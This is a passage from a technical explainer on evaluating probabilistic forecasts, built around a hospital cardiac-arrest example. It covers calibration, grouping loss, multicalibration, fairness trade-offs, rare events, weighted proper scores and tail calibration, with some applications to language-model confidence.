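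A simple method of this kind uses only a record of how often it has rained after each percentage it forecasts. Suppose it has rained on 45% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 44% of the days with a 50% forecast. The method then picks one of these two forecasts at random. If it rains, choosing 50% moves that forecast's record closer to 50%, while choosing 40% moves that forecast's record further from 40%. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the accumulated errors grow much more slowly than the number of days. The opponent can't prevent this without knowing the random choice in advance. The gaps between the forecasts and how often it rains shrink to roughly the spacing between the percentages, so a finer set of percentages makes them smaller.

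According to *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), the ECE this kind of calibration guarantees falls with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many. Even a long calibrated record is not evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart conclude that assessors should test experts by their Brier score and not by calibration alone. No method can guarantee a low Brier score, because if each day's outcome is a fair coin toss, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.25.

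The Foster–Vohra method would require a forecaster to discard whatever they know about the weather, but Foster and Hart show that this isn't necessary. Their procedure, *calibeating*, replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's miscalibration term, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. For the forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones, it would change the forecasts to 100% and 0% after one day of each, and the Brier score would fall from 0.0625 towards zero.

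Calibeating would replace each of the hospital program's 1% forecasts with the arrest rate among earlier patients who received that forecast. After 1,000 such patients, that rate would typically be within about half a percentage point of the true 3%. The hospital would need to record every outcome, and the first patients would benefit little.

The guarantee also depends on the score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier measure is calibrated by every proper score with a finite maximum. But a forecaster who beats another under one proper score may not do so under a different one, because resolution can rise under one score while it falls under the other. The running-frequency procedure works for every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast, which excludes log loss. The running frequency stays at 0% until the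 first of the 1% patients has an arrest, and that arrest would make the program's log loss infinite.

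## How can a model that is wrong about a subgroup get a good score?

An assessor could have caught the miscalibrated hospital program by counting arrests among the patients with a 1% forecast. But that check fails when errors in opposite directions cancel. A program's forecasts can be right on average at every percentage and still badly understate the risk for a recognisable group of patients.

Suppose the program gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of cardiac arrest, and 100 of them have one, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But 900 of the patients belong to group A, whose risk is 7%, and the other 100 belong to group B, perhaps patients on dialysis, whose risk is 37%.

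| Group | Patients | Arrests | Actual risk | Brier score of a 10% forecast | Brier score of the group's actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 63 | 7% | 0.0660 | 0.0651 |
| B | 100 | 37 | 37% | 0.3060 | 0.2331 |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0819 |

The program predicts 10 arrests in group B, and 37 occur. The usual calibration checks don't detect this. The reliability diagram has a single point, which lies on the diagonal, and the miscalibration term and the ECE are both zero. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it can only replace 10% with another figure for all 1,000 patients, and 10% is already the best single figure.

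The program's Brier score is 0.0900, while forecasts of 7% for group A and 37% for group B would score 0.0819. The difference of 0.0081 is all grouping loss, the penalty for giving one probability to patients whose risks differ. Group B contributes 0.1 × 0.27² = 0.00729 and group A contributes 0.9 × 0.03² = 0.00081. Under log loss, the separate forecasts would lower the score from 0.325 to 0.294, and the miscalibration term is again zero.

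If these were the only patients, the program's skill score would be zero, which would at least show that it was just giving everyone the base rate. But suppose the test includes another 9,000 patients, and the program correctly gives 8,000 of them a 1% risk and the other 1,000 a 60% risk. Its Brier score is now 0.0409, and its skill score is 43%. Giving groups A and B their actual risks would raise the skill score to only 44%.

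### The smaller the group, the smaller the penalty

Understating a 37% risk as 10% adds 0.0729 to the expected Brier score of each patient in group B. The overall score is an average over everyone in the test, so the effect on it depends on group B's share of the patients. The next table keeps group B's risk at 37% and the overall risk at 10%, and varies the size of group B.

| Group B's share of patients | Group A's risk | Score if everyone gets 10% | Score with group-aware forecasts | Grouping loss |
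|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.0900 | 0.0718 | 0.0182 |
| 10% | 7.0% | 0.0900 | 0.0819 | 0.0081 |
| 1% | 9.7% | 0.0900 | 0.0893 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | 9.97% | 0.0900 | 0.0899 | 0.00007 |

When group B is 1% of the patients, the grouping loss is 0.0007. In a test of 10,000 patients from this population, chance alone can easily move the total score by 0.005 in either direction.

By the same arithmetic, a model with a nearly perfect score can still make large errors in a small group. If a model's average Brier score exceeds the best possible score by e, the average excess in a group with a share s of the cases can be as high as e/s, which means a typical error of √(e/s). For example, if e is 0.001, the forecasts for a group that makes up 1% of the cases could be off by √0.1, or about 32 percentage points. In practice the assessor doesn't know e, because nobody knows the best possible score.

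### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

In 2015 Meelis Kull and Peter Flach published a split of proper scores that, unlike Murphy's, separates grouping loss from the unpredictability of the events:

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Let p be the forecast probability, r the event's frequency among all cases with that forecast, and t the true risk of an individual case. For the Brier score, the three parts are the averages of (p − r)², (r − t)² and t(1 − t).

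A case with forecast p and true probability t has an expected Brier score of (p − t)² + t(1 − t). If r is the average of t among cases with the same forecast, then (p − t)² equals (p − r)² + (r − t)² + 2(p − r)(r − t), and the last term averages to zero over those cases. For other proper scores, the excess score replaces the squared differences.

In the hospital example, the parts are 0 + 0.0081 + 0.0819 = 0.0900. The first is the miscalibration term, and the other two add up to the refinement loss.

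The "true risk" t is the risk given everything recorded about the patient in the program's data. If some patients in group B are in more danger for a reason the records don't include, the resulting loss counts as irreducible, even though a hospital better equipped to collect data could reduce it.

### How to estimate grouping loss

Nobody can observe t, so we can't calculate the grouping loss directly, but we can find a lower bound. Splitting the patients with a 10% forecast into groups A and B gives a bound of 0.0081. This counts only the variation in risk between the two groups, so the true grouping loss is larger if risk also varies within either group.

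Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Sort the model's forecasts into bins of similar confidence, typically 15.
2. Within each bin, use half of the data to train a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no splits, to find regions where the event is more or less frequent. For a neural network, the tree splits on the network's internal description of each case instead of on named groups.
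3. Use the other half of the data to measure the event's frequency in each region, and average the squared gaps from the frequency in the whole bin.
4. Subtract the part of this figure that comes from chance and the part that comes from putting slightly different forecasts in the same bin.

Without the last step, chance differences between regions would look like a grouping loss of about 0.003 if each region had 30 cases and every case had a 10% risk.

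They applied the procedure to 15 image classifiers and larger versions of several of them, all trained on ordinary photographs. One test used 30,000 renditions of the same kinds of object, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami figures. They also tested BART, a language model trained to predict whether a question belonged to a stated topic. The table gives some of the results. The predicted event is that the classifier's label is right or, for BART, that the question belongs to the topic.

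| Model | Test cases | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (minimum) | Grouping loss after recalibration (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | Renditions | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16 | Renditions | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Inception | Renditions | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | Ordinary photographs | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
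| BART | Topics it had trained on | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART | New topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Isotonic regression removed almost all of the image classifiers' calibration loss but left their grouping loss about the same. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny looked perfectly calibrated on the renditions, but a grouping loss of 0.039 means its confidence was typically off by at least 20 percentage points. It was strongly overconfident about some kinds of picture and underconfident about others. Across the board, the classifiers tended to be more accurate on sketches than their confidence suggested, and less accurate on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

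The procedure found little or no grouping loss on cases like those in the training data. This is encouraging, but the estimates are lower bounds, so a figure near zero may only mean that the tree missed the relevant split. These networks are also small by current standards. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same approach to the confidence of large language models and found substantial grouping loss, both for groups the researchers defined and for groups a tree found.

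### Multicalibration

One remedy is to require calibration within each group. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues that language models need this because one model answers very different kinds of questions. The model's confidence could be perfectly calibrated overall but too low for questions about state capitals and too high for citations of mathematical theorems.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls this requirement *multicalibration*. A model is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if, in every group and at every stated probability, the average true risk is within a small tolerance α of the stated one. The definition exempts a share of each group no larger than α. The groups can overlap, and a collection might include every combination of four recorded attributes.

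The collection of groups has to be large because forecasts can be calibrated for a few broad groups and still be wrong about subgroups within them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that predicts the same low probability of repaying a mortgage for everyone in a poor community. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they are too low for members who could easily repay.

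They also give an algorithm for correcting the forecasts. It starts with a forecast of 50% for everyone, but it can start with any existing model instead. For each group and each stated probability, the algorithm compares the average forecast with the observed frequency. If the gap is too large, it shifts the forecasts for those cases to close it. It repeats this until every gap is within the tolerance.

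In the hospital, the algorithm would start from 10% for everyone and find that 37% of group B patients have an arrest. Changing their forecasts to 37% lowers the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0827. It would then change group A's forecasts to 7%, which lowers the score to 0.0819. Each correction lowers the score by the share of patients affected times the square of the gap between their old forecast and their actual rate. Because the score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop.

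The algorithm takes longer when groups overlap. Suppose the collection also includes patients over eighty, and 150 of the patients in group A are over eighty and have a risk of 12%. The algorithm changes their forecasts from 7% to 12%. But the other 750 patients in group A still have a 7% forecast, and only 45 of them, or 6%, have an arrest. The algorithm therefore has to correct group A again.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a model can be made multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. For any model, there is a multicalibrated one whose average squared error is at most 6α higher, where α is the calibration error allowed. Corrections that change the forecasts substantially make them more accurate.

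### Small groups and unnamed groups

Multicalibration has two main limits: small groups contain too little data, and the collection may leave out a group that matters.

Suppose group B had only 10 patients, all with a 10% forecast. If their true risk were 37%, three or four of them would typically have an arrest. But if the hospital checked 1,000 groups of 10 patients whose true risk was 10%, about 13 of those groups would have four or more arrests by chance. A correction based on so few cases could easily make the forecasts worse.

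In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee, the number of cases needed grows with 1/α^5.5 and with 1/γ^1.5, where α is the tolerance and γ is the share of the smallest group. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number by about 45, and protecting groups a tenth of the size multiplies it by about 32. Adding groups requires relatively little extra data, because the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. However, computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and they show that no method can be fast for every possible collection of groups.

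*Multiaccuracy* is much weaker than multicalibration and easier to achieve. It requires only that the average forecast in each group match the average outcome, without checking each forecast probability separately. If everyone in a group has a 50% risk, a model that assigns 100% to half of them and 0% to the rest is multiaccurate. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise that also requires the errors in each group to be uncorrelated with the forecasts. The model above would fail, because its high forecasts are all too high and its low ones all too low. The compromise prevents this kind of overconfidence but needs less data than full multicalibration.

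No method can correct the forecasts for dialysis patients if the records don't show who is on dialysis or anything related to it. If the records do contain such information, developers may not need to name the groups themselves. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on these features and the model's forecast, so the trees can find combinations where the forecast is wrong. It repeats this with the corrected forecasts until log loss on held-back data stops improving.

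Meta uses the method on hundreds of models, which make over a million predictions per second in total. In live comparisons on 27 models, it did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, which adjusts all forecasts along a single curve. Across more than 120 models, it improved log loss for 88.7% and ECE for 86.0%. These results are based on averages over all cases, so they show that the corrections helped overall but not how large the errors in the worst groups were before or after.

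### Evidence from language models and medicine

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show how much the choice of groups matters. They studied a program that estimates how likely an answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is to be correct. They had already multicalibrated the program by topic. For computer-security answers with an estimate between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the program looked accurate. They then split these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning.

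| Computer-security answers with estimates of 70–80% | Average estimate | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Model considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Model did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the worse group. The split therefore reveals a grouping loss of about 0.039, roughly 200 times the calibration loss of 0.0002. Fedorova and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it may be unusually bad.

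Across four sets of test questions, adding groups based on the model's reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Calibration by topic stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both the problem and the improvement. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can improve the score only if they carry information about the model's errors that the existing groups lack.

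Calibration can also vary with the people a case concerns. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the calibration of language models on 1,488 sentence pairs from a test for bias against LGBTQ people. Most of the models had a noticeably worse ECE for sentences that mentioned lesbian or trans people. Qwen2.5-7B was the worst calibrated overall and Gemma-2-9B the best. These are also all small models, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

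Medical studies often check subgroups with a different measure, the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every forecast for women would not change the AUROC among women.

For example, *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* tests a program that predicts how well nursing-home residents will manage everyday activities. The paper checks calibration for the residents as a whole, but uses the AUROC to compare groups by age, sex, race and cancer type. It notes that these comparisons concern discrimination (how well the program ranks residents) and are not a full measure of fairness. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* reports a Brier score of 0.1170 at a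 second institution for a model that looks for weak hearts in chest scans. It presents this score as evidence of stable calibration, although predicting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.144. The model's AUROC there was 0.762 overall, 0.758 for men and 0.752 for people aged 65 and over. These similar figures show that the model ranks patients about equally well in each group, but its predicted probabilities could still be too low in one of them.

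### Does minimising the score produce multicalibration?

Every correction in the hospital example lowered the Brier score. This suggests that a developer who minimized the score would get a multicalibrated model without having to name any groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this.

If a neural network is miscalibrated for a group that a small network with k nodes can identify, attaching the small network as a correction lowers the expected Brier score and adds roughly k nodes. So if the best network of a given size is miscalibrated for such a group, some slightly larger network has a noticeably lower score. The best possible score never gets worse as networks grow, and it can't fall below zero, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the network with the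 lowest expected Brier score is multicalibrated for all groups that a k-node network can identify. The result also holds for log loss.

The guarantee is weak for small groups because it limits each group's error multiplied by the group's share of the population. Group B is 10% of the patients and has an error of 27 points, so the product is 0.027, which a tolerance of 0.01 would rule out. If group B were 1% of the patients, the product would be 0.0027, and the same error would be allowed. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 would rule out the error in the smaller group too, but it allows many more exceptions. For groups that a 100-node network can recognise, the proof allows up to about a million exceptional network sizes at a tolerance of 0.01 and about 100 million at 0.001. Błasiok and colleagues show that adding a small penalty for network size avoids the exceptions.

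The theorem also concerns the best possible network for the whole population. It doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find that network or show how much data this would take, and Błasiok and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that fairness requires no extra work. The class of models must also be rich enough. The best logistic regression, a simple formula that weights and adds up the features, may not even be calibrated overall.

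Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) give a more practical version in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. They take an existing model and minimise its squared error with a collection of small decision trees, which split on the model's forecast and on group membership. They prove that the result is multicalibrated if repeating the procedure would barely lower the score, a condition they call *loss saturation*. The condition held on all their datasets, which included census records, faces, skin lesions and online comments. However, the guarantee only limits the multicalibration error to the square root of the possible improvement, so if the score could improve by 0.0001, the error could still be as large as 0.01.

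Jin and colleagues find that ordinary training without this extra step often falls short of multicalibration. They also cite earlier work in which such corrections made little difference on tabular data, so some models may already be close to multicalibrated. Minimising a proper score moves a model towards calibration within groups, but only weakly for small groups, so an assessor has to check the groups directly to know whether the model is calibrated for them.

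### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

Calibration within groups can conflict with another common standard of fairness, that a model should make errors equally often in each group. Both standards came up in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A report by Angwin and others found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups.

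Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that both sides could be right. They consider three conditions:

- The forecasts are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the event get the same average forecast in each group.
- People who don't have the event get the same average forecast in each group.

All three can hold only if the model predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The reason is simple. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average forecast for its members who have the event, and y the average for those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average forecast equal to b, so bx + (1 − b)y = b. Rearranging gives

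y/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b).

If x and y are the same in two groups, the left-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

In the hospital example, forecasting 10% for everyone meets the second and third conditions exactly, because every average is 10%. Now suppose nurses watch every patient whose forecast is above 20%. With the 10% forecasts, they watch nobody, so the error rates are the same in both groups, but they miss all 100 arrests. With forecasts of 7% for group A and 37% for group B, they watch everyone in group B and nobody in group A. They catch the 37 arrests in group B, but the error rates are now as unequal as they could be, because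 all 63 patients in group B who don't have an arrest are false alarms and all 63 arrests in group A are missed.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one standard over the other. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prefer calibration where the underlying risks differ, as with Tay–Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that lowering Ashkenazi patients' estimates to equalise error rates would help nobody, though they accept that correcting for past discrimination may justify equal error rates in other settings. When nurses use the percentages to decide whom to watch, understating group B's risk endangers those patients, so a safety assessment needs calibration within groups even if most of the false alarms are then in group B.

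## What does an average score say about rare disasters and changed conditions?

Errors that affect only a few patients, or that concern a rare event, have little effect on an average score. Suppose every patient who takes a certain drug has a 1 in 1,000 risk of a severe allergic reaction. Program A correctly states the risk as 0.1%, while program B understates it tenfold, as 0.01%. In a test of 1,000 patients, the chance that nobody has a reaction is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If nobody does, B gets the better score under both rules because its forecast is closer to zero.

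### How many cases does it take to expose the error?

A has the better expected score, but chance can easily hide this advantage in a small test. A common standard is that the expected advantage should be at least two standard errors.

On any one patient, A's advantage can take only two values. Under the Brier score, A does worse than B by 0.00000099 if the patient has no reaction, and better by 0.00179901 if the patient has one. These values are 0.0018 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.0018 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.0000569. The average advantage is the excess score of B's forecast, (0.001 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000081. In a test of n patients, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, so the advantage reaches two standard errors when

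n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ average advantage)².

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A's average advantage per patient | 0.00000081 | 0.00140 |
| Standard deviation of the advantage | 0.0000569 | 0.0728 |
| Patients needed | about 20,000 | about 11,000 |
| A wins if the reaction rate is above | 5.5 in 10,000 | 3.9 in 10,000 |

The last row shows why log loss needs only about half as many patients. The Brier score favours whichever forecast is closer to the observed rate, so A wins only if that rate is above the midpoint of the two forecasts. Log loss penalises a forecast more heavily than the Brier score does for understating a small risk, so A can win with fewer reactions. In tests of these sizes, B would still win one or two times in a hundred.

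The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the risk. If the true risk were one in a million and B again understated it tenfold, the test would need about 20 million cases with the Brier score and 11 million with log loss.

An assessor who only wants to know whether B's figure is believable can use fewer patients by counting reactions. The chance of at least two reactions among 3,000 patients is 80%, but it would be only 4% if B were right.

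Some risks are too rare to estimate in practice by counting how often they occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chance that a language model produces a particular harmful output, which may be between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Such outputs are almost certain to occur if enough people use the model, but sampling answers until one appears would take far too much computation. The paper instead breaks the rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if each of three steps has a 1% chance given the one before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance. The paper also proposes a family of proper scores for grading such estimates, which can penalise understatement more than overstatement and, unlike log loss, stay finite when the estimate is zero.

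### Rare events in a mixed test

Rare events also have little effect on the average when a test mixes them with more evenly balanced questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who stated the base rate every time would score 0.25 on the coin tosses and 0.0475 on the rare events, averaging 0.149.

Now suppose one forecaster has perfect foresight about the rare events but says 50% on every coin toss. This forecaster scores 0 on the rare events and 0.25 on the coin tosses, for an average of 0.125. A rival who has no idea which of the rare events will happen, but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses, averages about 0.10. A benchmark that reports only the average Brier score would therefore rank the rival higher.

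Rare events leave little room to improve an average score. For an event with a 1% risk, perfect foresight improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0099 over always forecasting 1%. Distinguishing 40% risks from 60% risks, instead of forecasting 50% for both, improves it by 0.01.

Log loss narrows the gap between the two forecasters but doesn't reverse it. If the rival gets the 0.15 by forecasting either 82% or 18% on each coin toss and is calibrated, their average log loss is 0.338, still slightly better than the 0.347 of the forecaster with perfect foresight.

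### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards exaggeration. If an assessor scores only the patients who had a reaction, the Brier score of a forecast p is always (1 − p)², so a forecaster gets the best score by predicting a reaction with probability 1 for every patient.

Giving the disasters extra weight causes the same problem in a milder form. If each reaction counts w times, a forecaster who believes the risk is q gets the best expected score, under both the Brier score and log loss, by stating

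wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q).

With a weight of 99, someone who believes the risk is 1% should say 50%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a worse forecaster look better. In its simulation, each outcome varies randomly around a mean that changes from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows the mean and states it. The "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5, which is 2.5 times the outcomes' overall standard deviation. Over all cases, the average squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, it is 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist.

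This is called the *forecaster's dilemma*, because the public tends to judge forecasters after a catastrophe. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn people before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

Forecasts about AI raise the same problem. In 2022, a tournament on existential risk asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers and some nearer-term developments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests of ability, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The experts look much better on these three results, but anyone who had exaggerated AI progress would look better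 still. Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Lerch and colleagues show that assessors can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A hospital can examine all the patients to whom a program gave a risk above 20%, because that group includes the false alarms. Another solution, used by *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) to test language models on simulated worlds, is to select rare events by their known probability before drawing any outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* also finds that the models set their upper limits too low when forecasting further ahead, so they underestimate how extreme outcomes can be.

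### Weighted scores that stay proper

Many disasters are extreme values of something measurable, such as rainfall or wind speed. A forecaster can then state a probability distribution, which gives the probability of exceeding each level. The usual score for such forecasts is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). It treats each level as a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than 30 mm of rain will fall, and adds up the Brier scores over all levels.

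An assessor can emphasise extremes by adding up the Brier scores only for high rainfall levels, such as those above 100 mm. This *threshold-weighted* CRPS remains proper because the weights depend on the rainfall level being forecast, not on how much rain fell. A day with 5 mm of rain still counts, so a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of more than 100 mm is penalised for the false alarm.

The logarithmic score has a similar version, called the *censored likelihood* score. When the outcome is above the chosen level, the score depends on how likely the forecaster considered that exact amount. When it is below, the score depends only on the stated probability of staying below. A related score, the *conditional likelihood*, ignores all outcomes below the level. It is also proper, but it measures only how well the forecast describes the size of extremes, so a forecaster could double the stated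 chance of an extreme without changing the score.

The table gives results from the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, where lower scores are better. Of the four scores, only the one in the third column is improper, and the extremist ranks first only on that score. The third forecaster ignores the changing mean and gives the same overall distribution every time.

| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% only | Censored likelihood | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
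|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 | 0.018 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 | 0.575 |
| Same distribution every time | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 | 0.019 |

Weighting doesn't make up for a lack of data. Lerch and colleagues also simulated a comparison between the true distribution and a rival with heavier tails, which gives more probability to extremes. When the level of interest was far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than tests based on the weighted scores. This fits Neyman and Pearson's theorem that, if one of two distributions is the true one, the most powerful test between them uses the likelihood ratio. The difference in log scores is the logarithm of that ratio, so discarding information about ordinary outcomes can only weaken the test.

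Weighted scores have been useful in a current debate over whether AI weather models can predict extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a weighted CRPS to compare three AI models with the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model. The ranking stayed largely the same even at record-breaking levels, and two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) disputes a claim by Zhang and others that AI models underestimate record-breaking extremes more than physics-based models do. It finds that AI models that forecast probabilities missed far fewer heat records than the European centre's ensemble.

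### Why no expected score can guarantee the right tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that a forecast can have a badly wrong tail and still get almost the best possible expected score. However small a gap in expected score we choose, some forecast with the wrong tail comes within that gap of the true distribution. The theorem holds for every proper score, including the weighted ones, under three conditions:

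- All the expected scores are finite.
- Forecasters may state any mixture of two permitted distributions.
- At least one permitted distribution has a heavier tail than the true one.

The proof mixes a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose the damage from a flood follows an exponential distribution with an average of $1 million, so damage above $100 million is practically impossible. A forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 99.9% and gives the other 0.1% to a distribution in which the chance of damage above $x million is 1/x^1.5, for x of at least 1. The combined forecast gives a one-in-a-million chance of damage above $100 million.

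Suppose a forecast gives 99.9% weight to the true distribution and 0.1% to a heavy-tailed one. It assigns every outcome at least 99.9% of its true likelihood, so its expected log score is at most −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001 worse than the perfect forecast's. Its expected CRPS is only 0.0000004 worse than the perfect forecast's 0.5. Reducing the weight of the heavy-tailed part makes these gaps as small as we like, but the forecast still has a heavy tail at any weight above zero.

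The forecaster in this example overstates the extreme risk, but understating it is more dangerous and just as hard to detect. If the mixture is the true distribution and the forecaster leaves out the heavy-tailed part, the gap in CRPS is the same and the gap in log score is still below 0.002.

A strictly proper score still ranks the true distribution first, but a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best one. A nearly perfect expected score therefore doesn't show that the tail is right. The same is true of any feature of a mixture that depends only on its more extreme component, such as the largest possible outcome or the rate at which the tail shrinks. Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme features are easier to assess. These include a high quantile, such as the damage that only 1% of floods exceed, and the average damage in those floods,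 although forecasters must state the average together with the quantile.

### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using several scores together doesn't avoid the problem. They propose checking the tail directly, with two tests at a high level such as 15 mm of rain in a day:

- *Occurrence*: the number of days above the level should match the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it.
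- *Severity*: on those days, the amount by which rainfall exceeds the level should follow the distribution that the forecast gives for such days.

A forecast is *tail calibrated* if it passes both tests as the level rises towards the most extreme possible outcome. Both tests are necessary because a forecaster who describes the size of heavy rainfall correctly but gives it a hundredth of its true probability would pass the severity test and fail the occurrence test.

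Allen and colleagues applied the tests to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared two statistical corrections of the European centre's ensemble, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, so someone choosing by CRPS would have picked it. But its tails were much too light, which made its forecasts of heavy rain unreliable, and it failed both tests decisively at 10 mm and 15 mm. The other version was close to tail calibrated, although it still showed some departures in the tests.

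As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster can pass these tests without much knowledge by stating the same long-run distribution of rainfall every day. The tests also need some outcomes above the chosen level, so they can't confirm forecasts for events more extreme than any on record.

Developers can also use these ideas in training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) considers training with weighted scores, or with the usual score plus a penalty for tail miscalibration.

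### The chance of a disaster and the size of the harm

Even a correct probability of disaster does not indicate how bad the disaster will be. A forecast that misses a flood gets the same Brier score whether the flood kills two people or 20,000.

Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that skill at yes-or-no forecasts may be weak evidence of skill at managing risk. The correct way to calculate the expected harm from outcomes above some level is to average the harm over all of those outcomes, whereas a common shortcut multiplies the probability of exceeding the level by the harm at exactly that level.

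For a normal distribution, the shortcut and the correct figure nearly agree: at the level that outcomes exceed once in 1,000 times, the correct figure is less than 10% higher. But the harm from wars, earthquakes and similar disasters often follows a *Pareto* distribution, at least for the largest events. The chance of exceeding x is then proportional to 1/x^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The correct figure is α/(α − 1) times the shortcut at any level, or 11 times the shortcut if α is 1.1.

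Probability and expected harm can also move in opposite directions. Suppose harm averages 100 and follows a lognormal distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. If its spread parameter σ rises from 0.5 to 2 while the average stays the same, the chance of harm above 100 falls from 40% to 16%, but the contribution of those outcomes to the average rises from 60 to 84. A forecaster who correctly reports that harm above 100 has become less likely could make the danger seem to have decreased.

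Taleb accepts that some outcomes are yes-or-no, such as whether a single patient survives. His objection is therefore weak against the cardiac-arrest program. It is much stronger against a forecast that "an epidemic" will occur, because epidemics vary so much in size.

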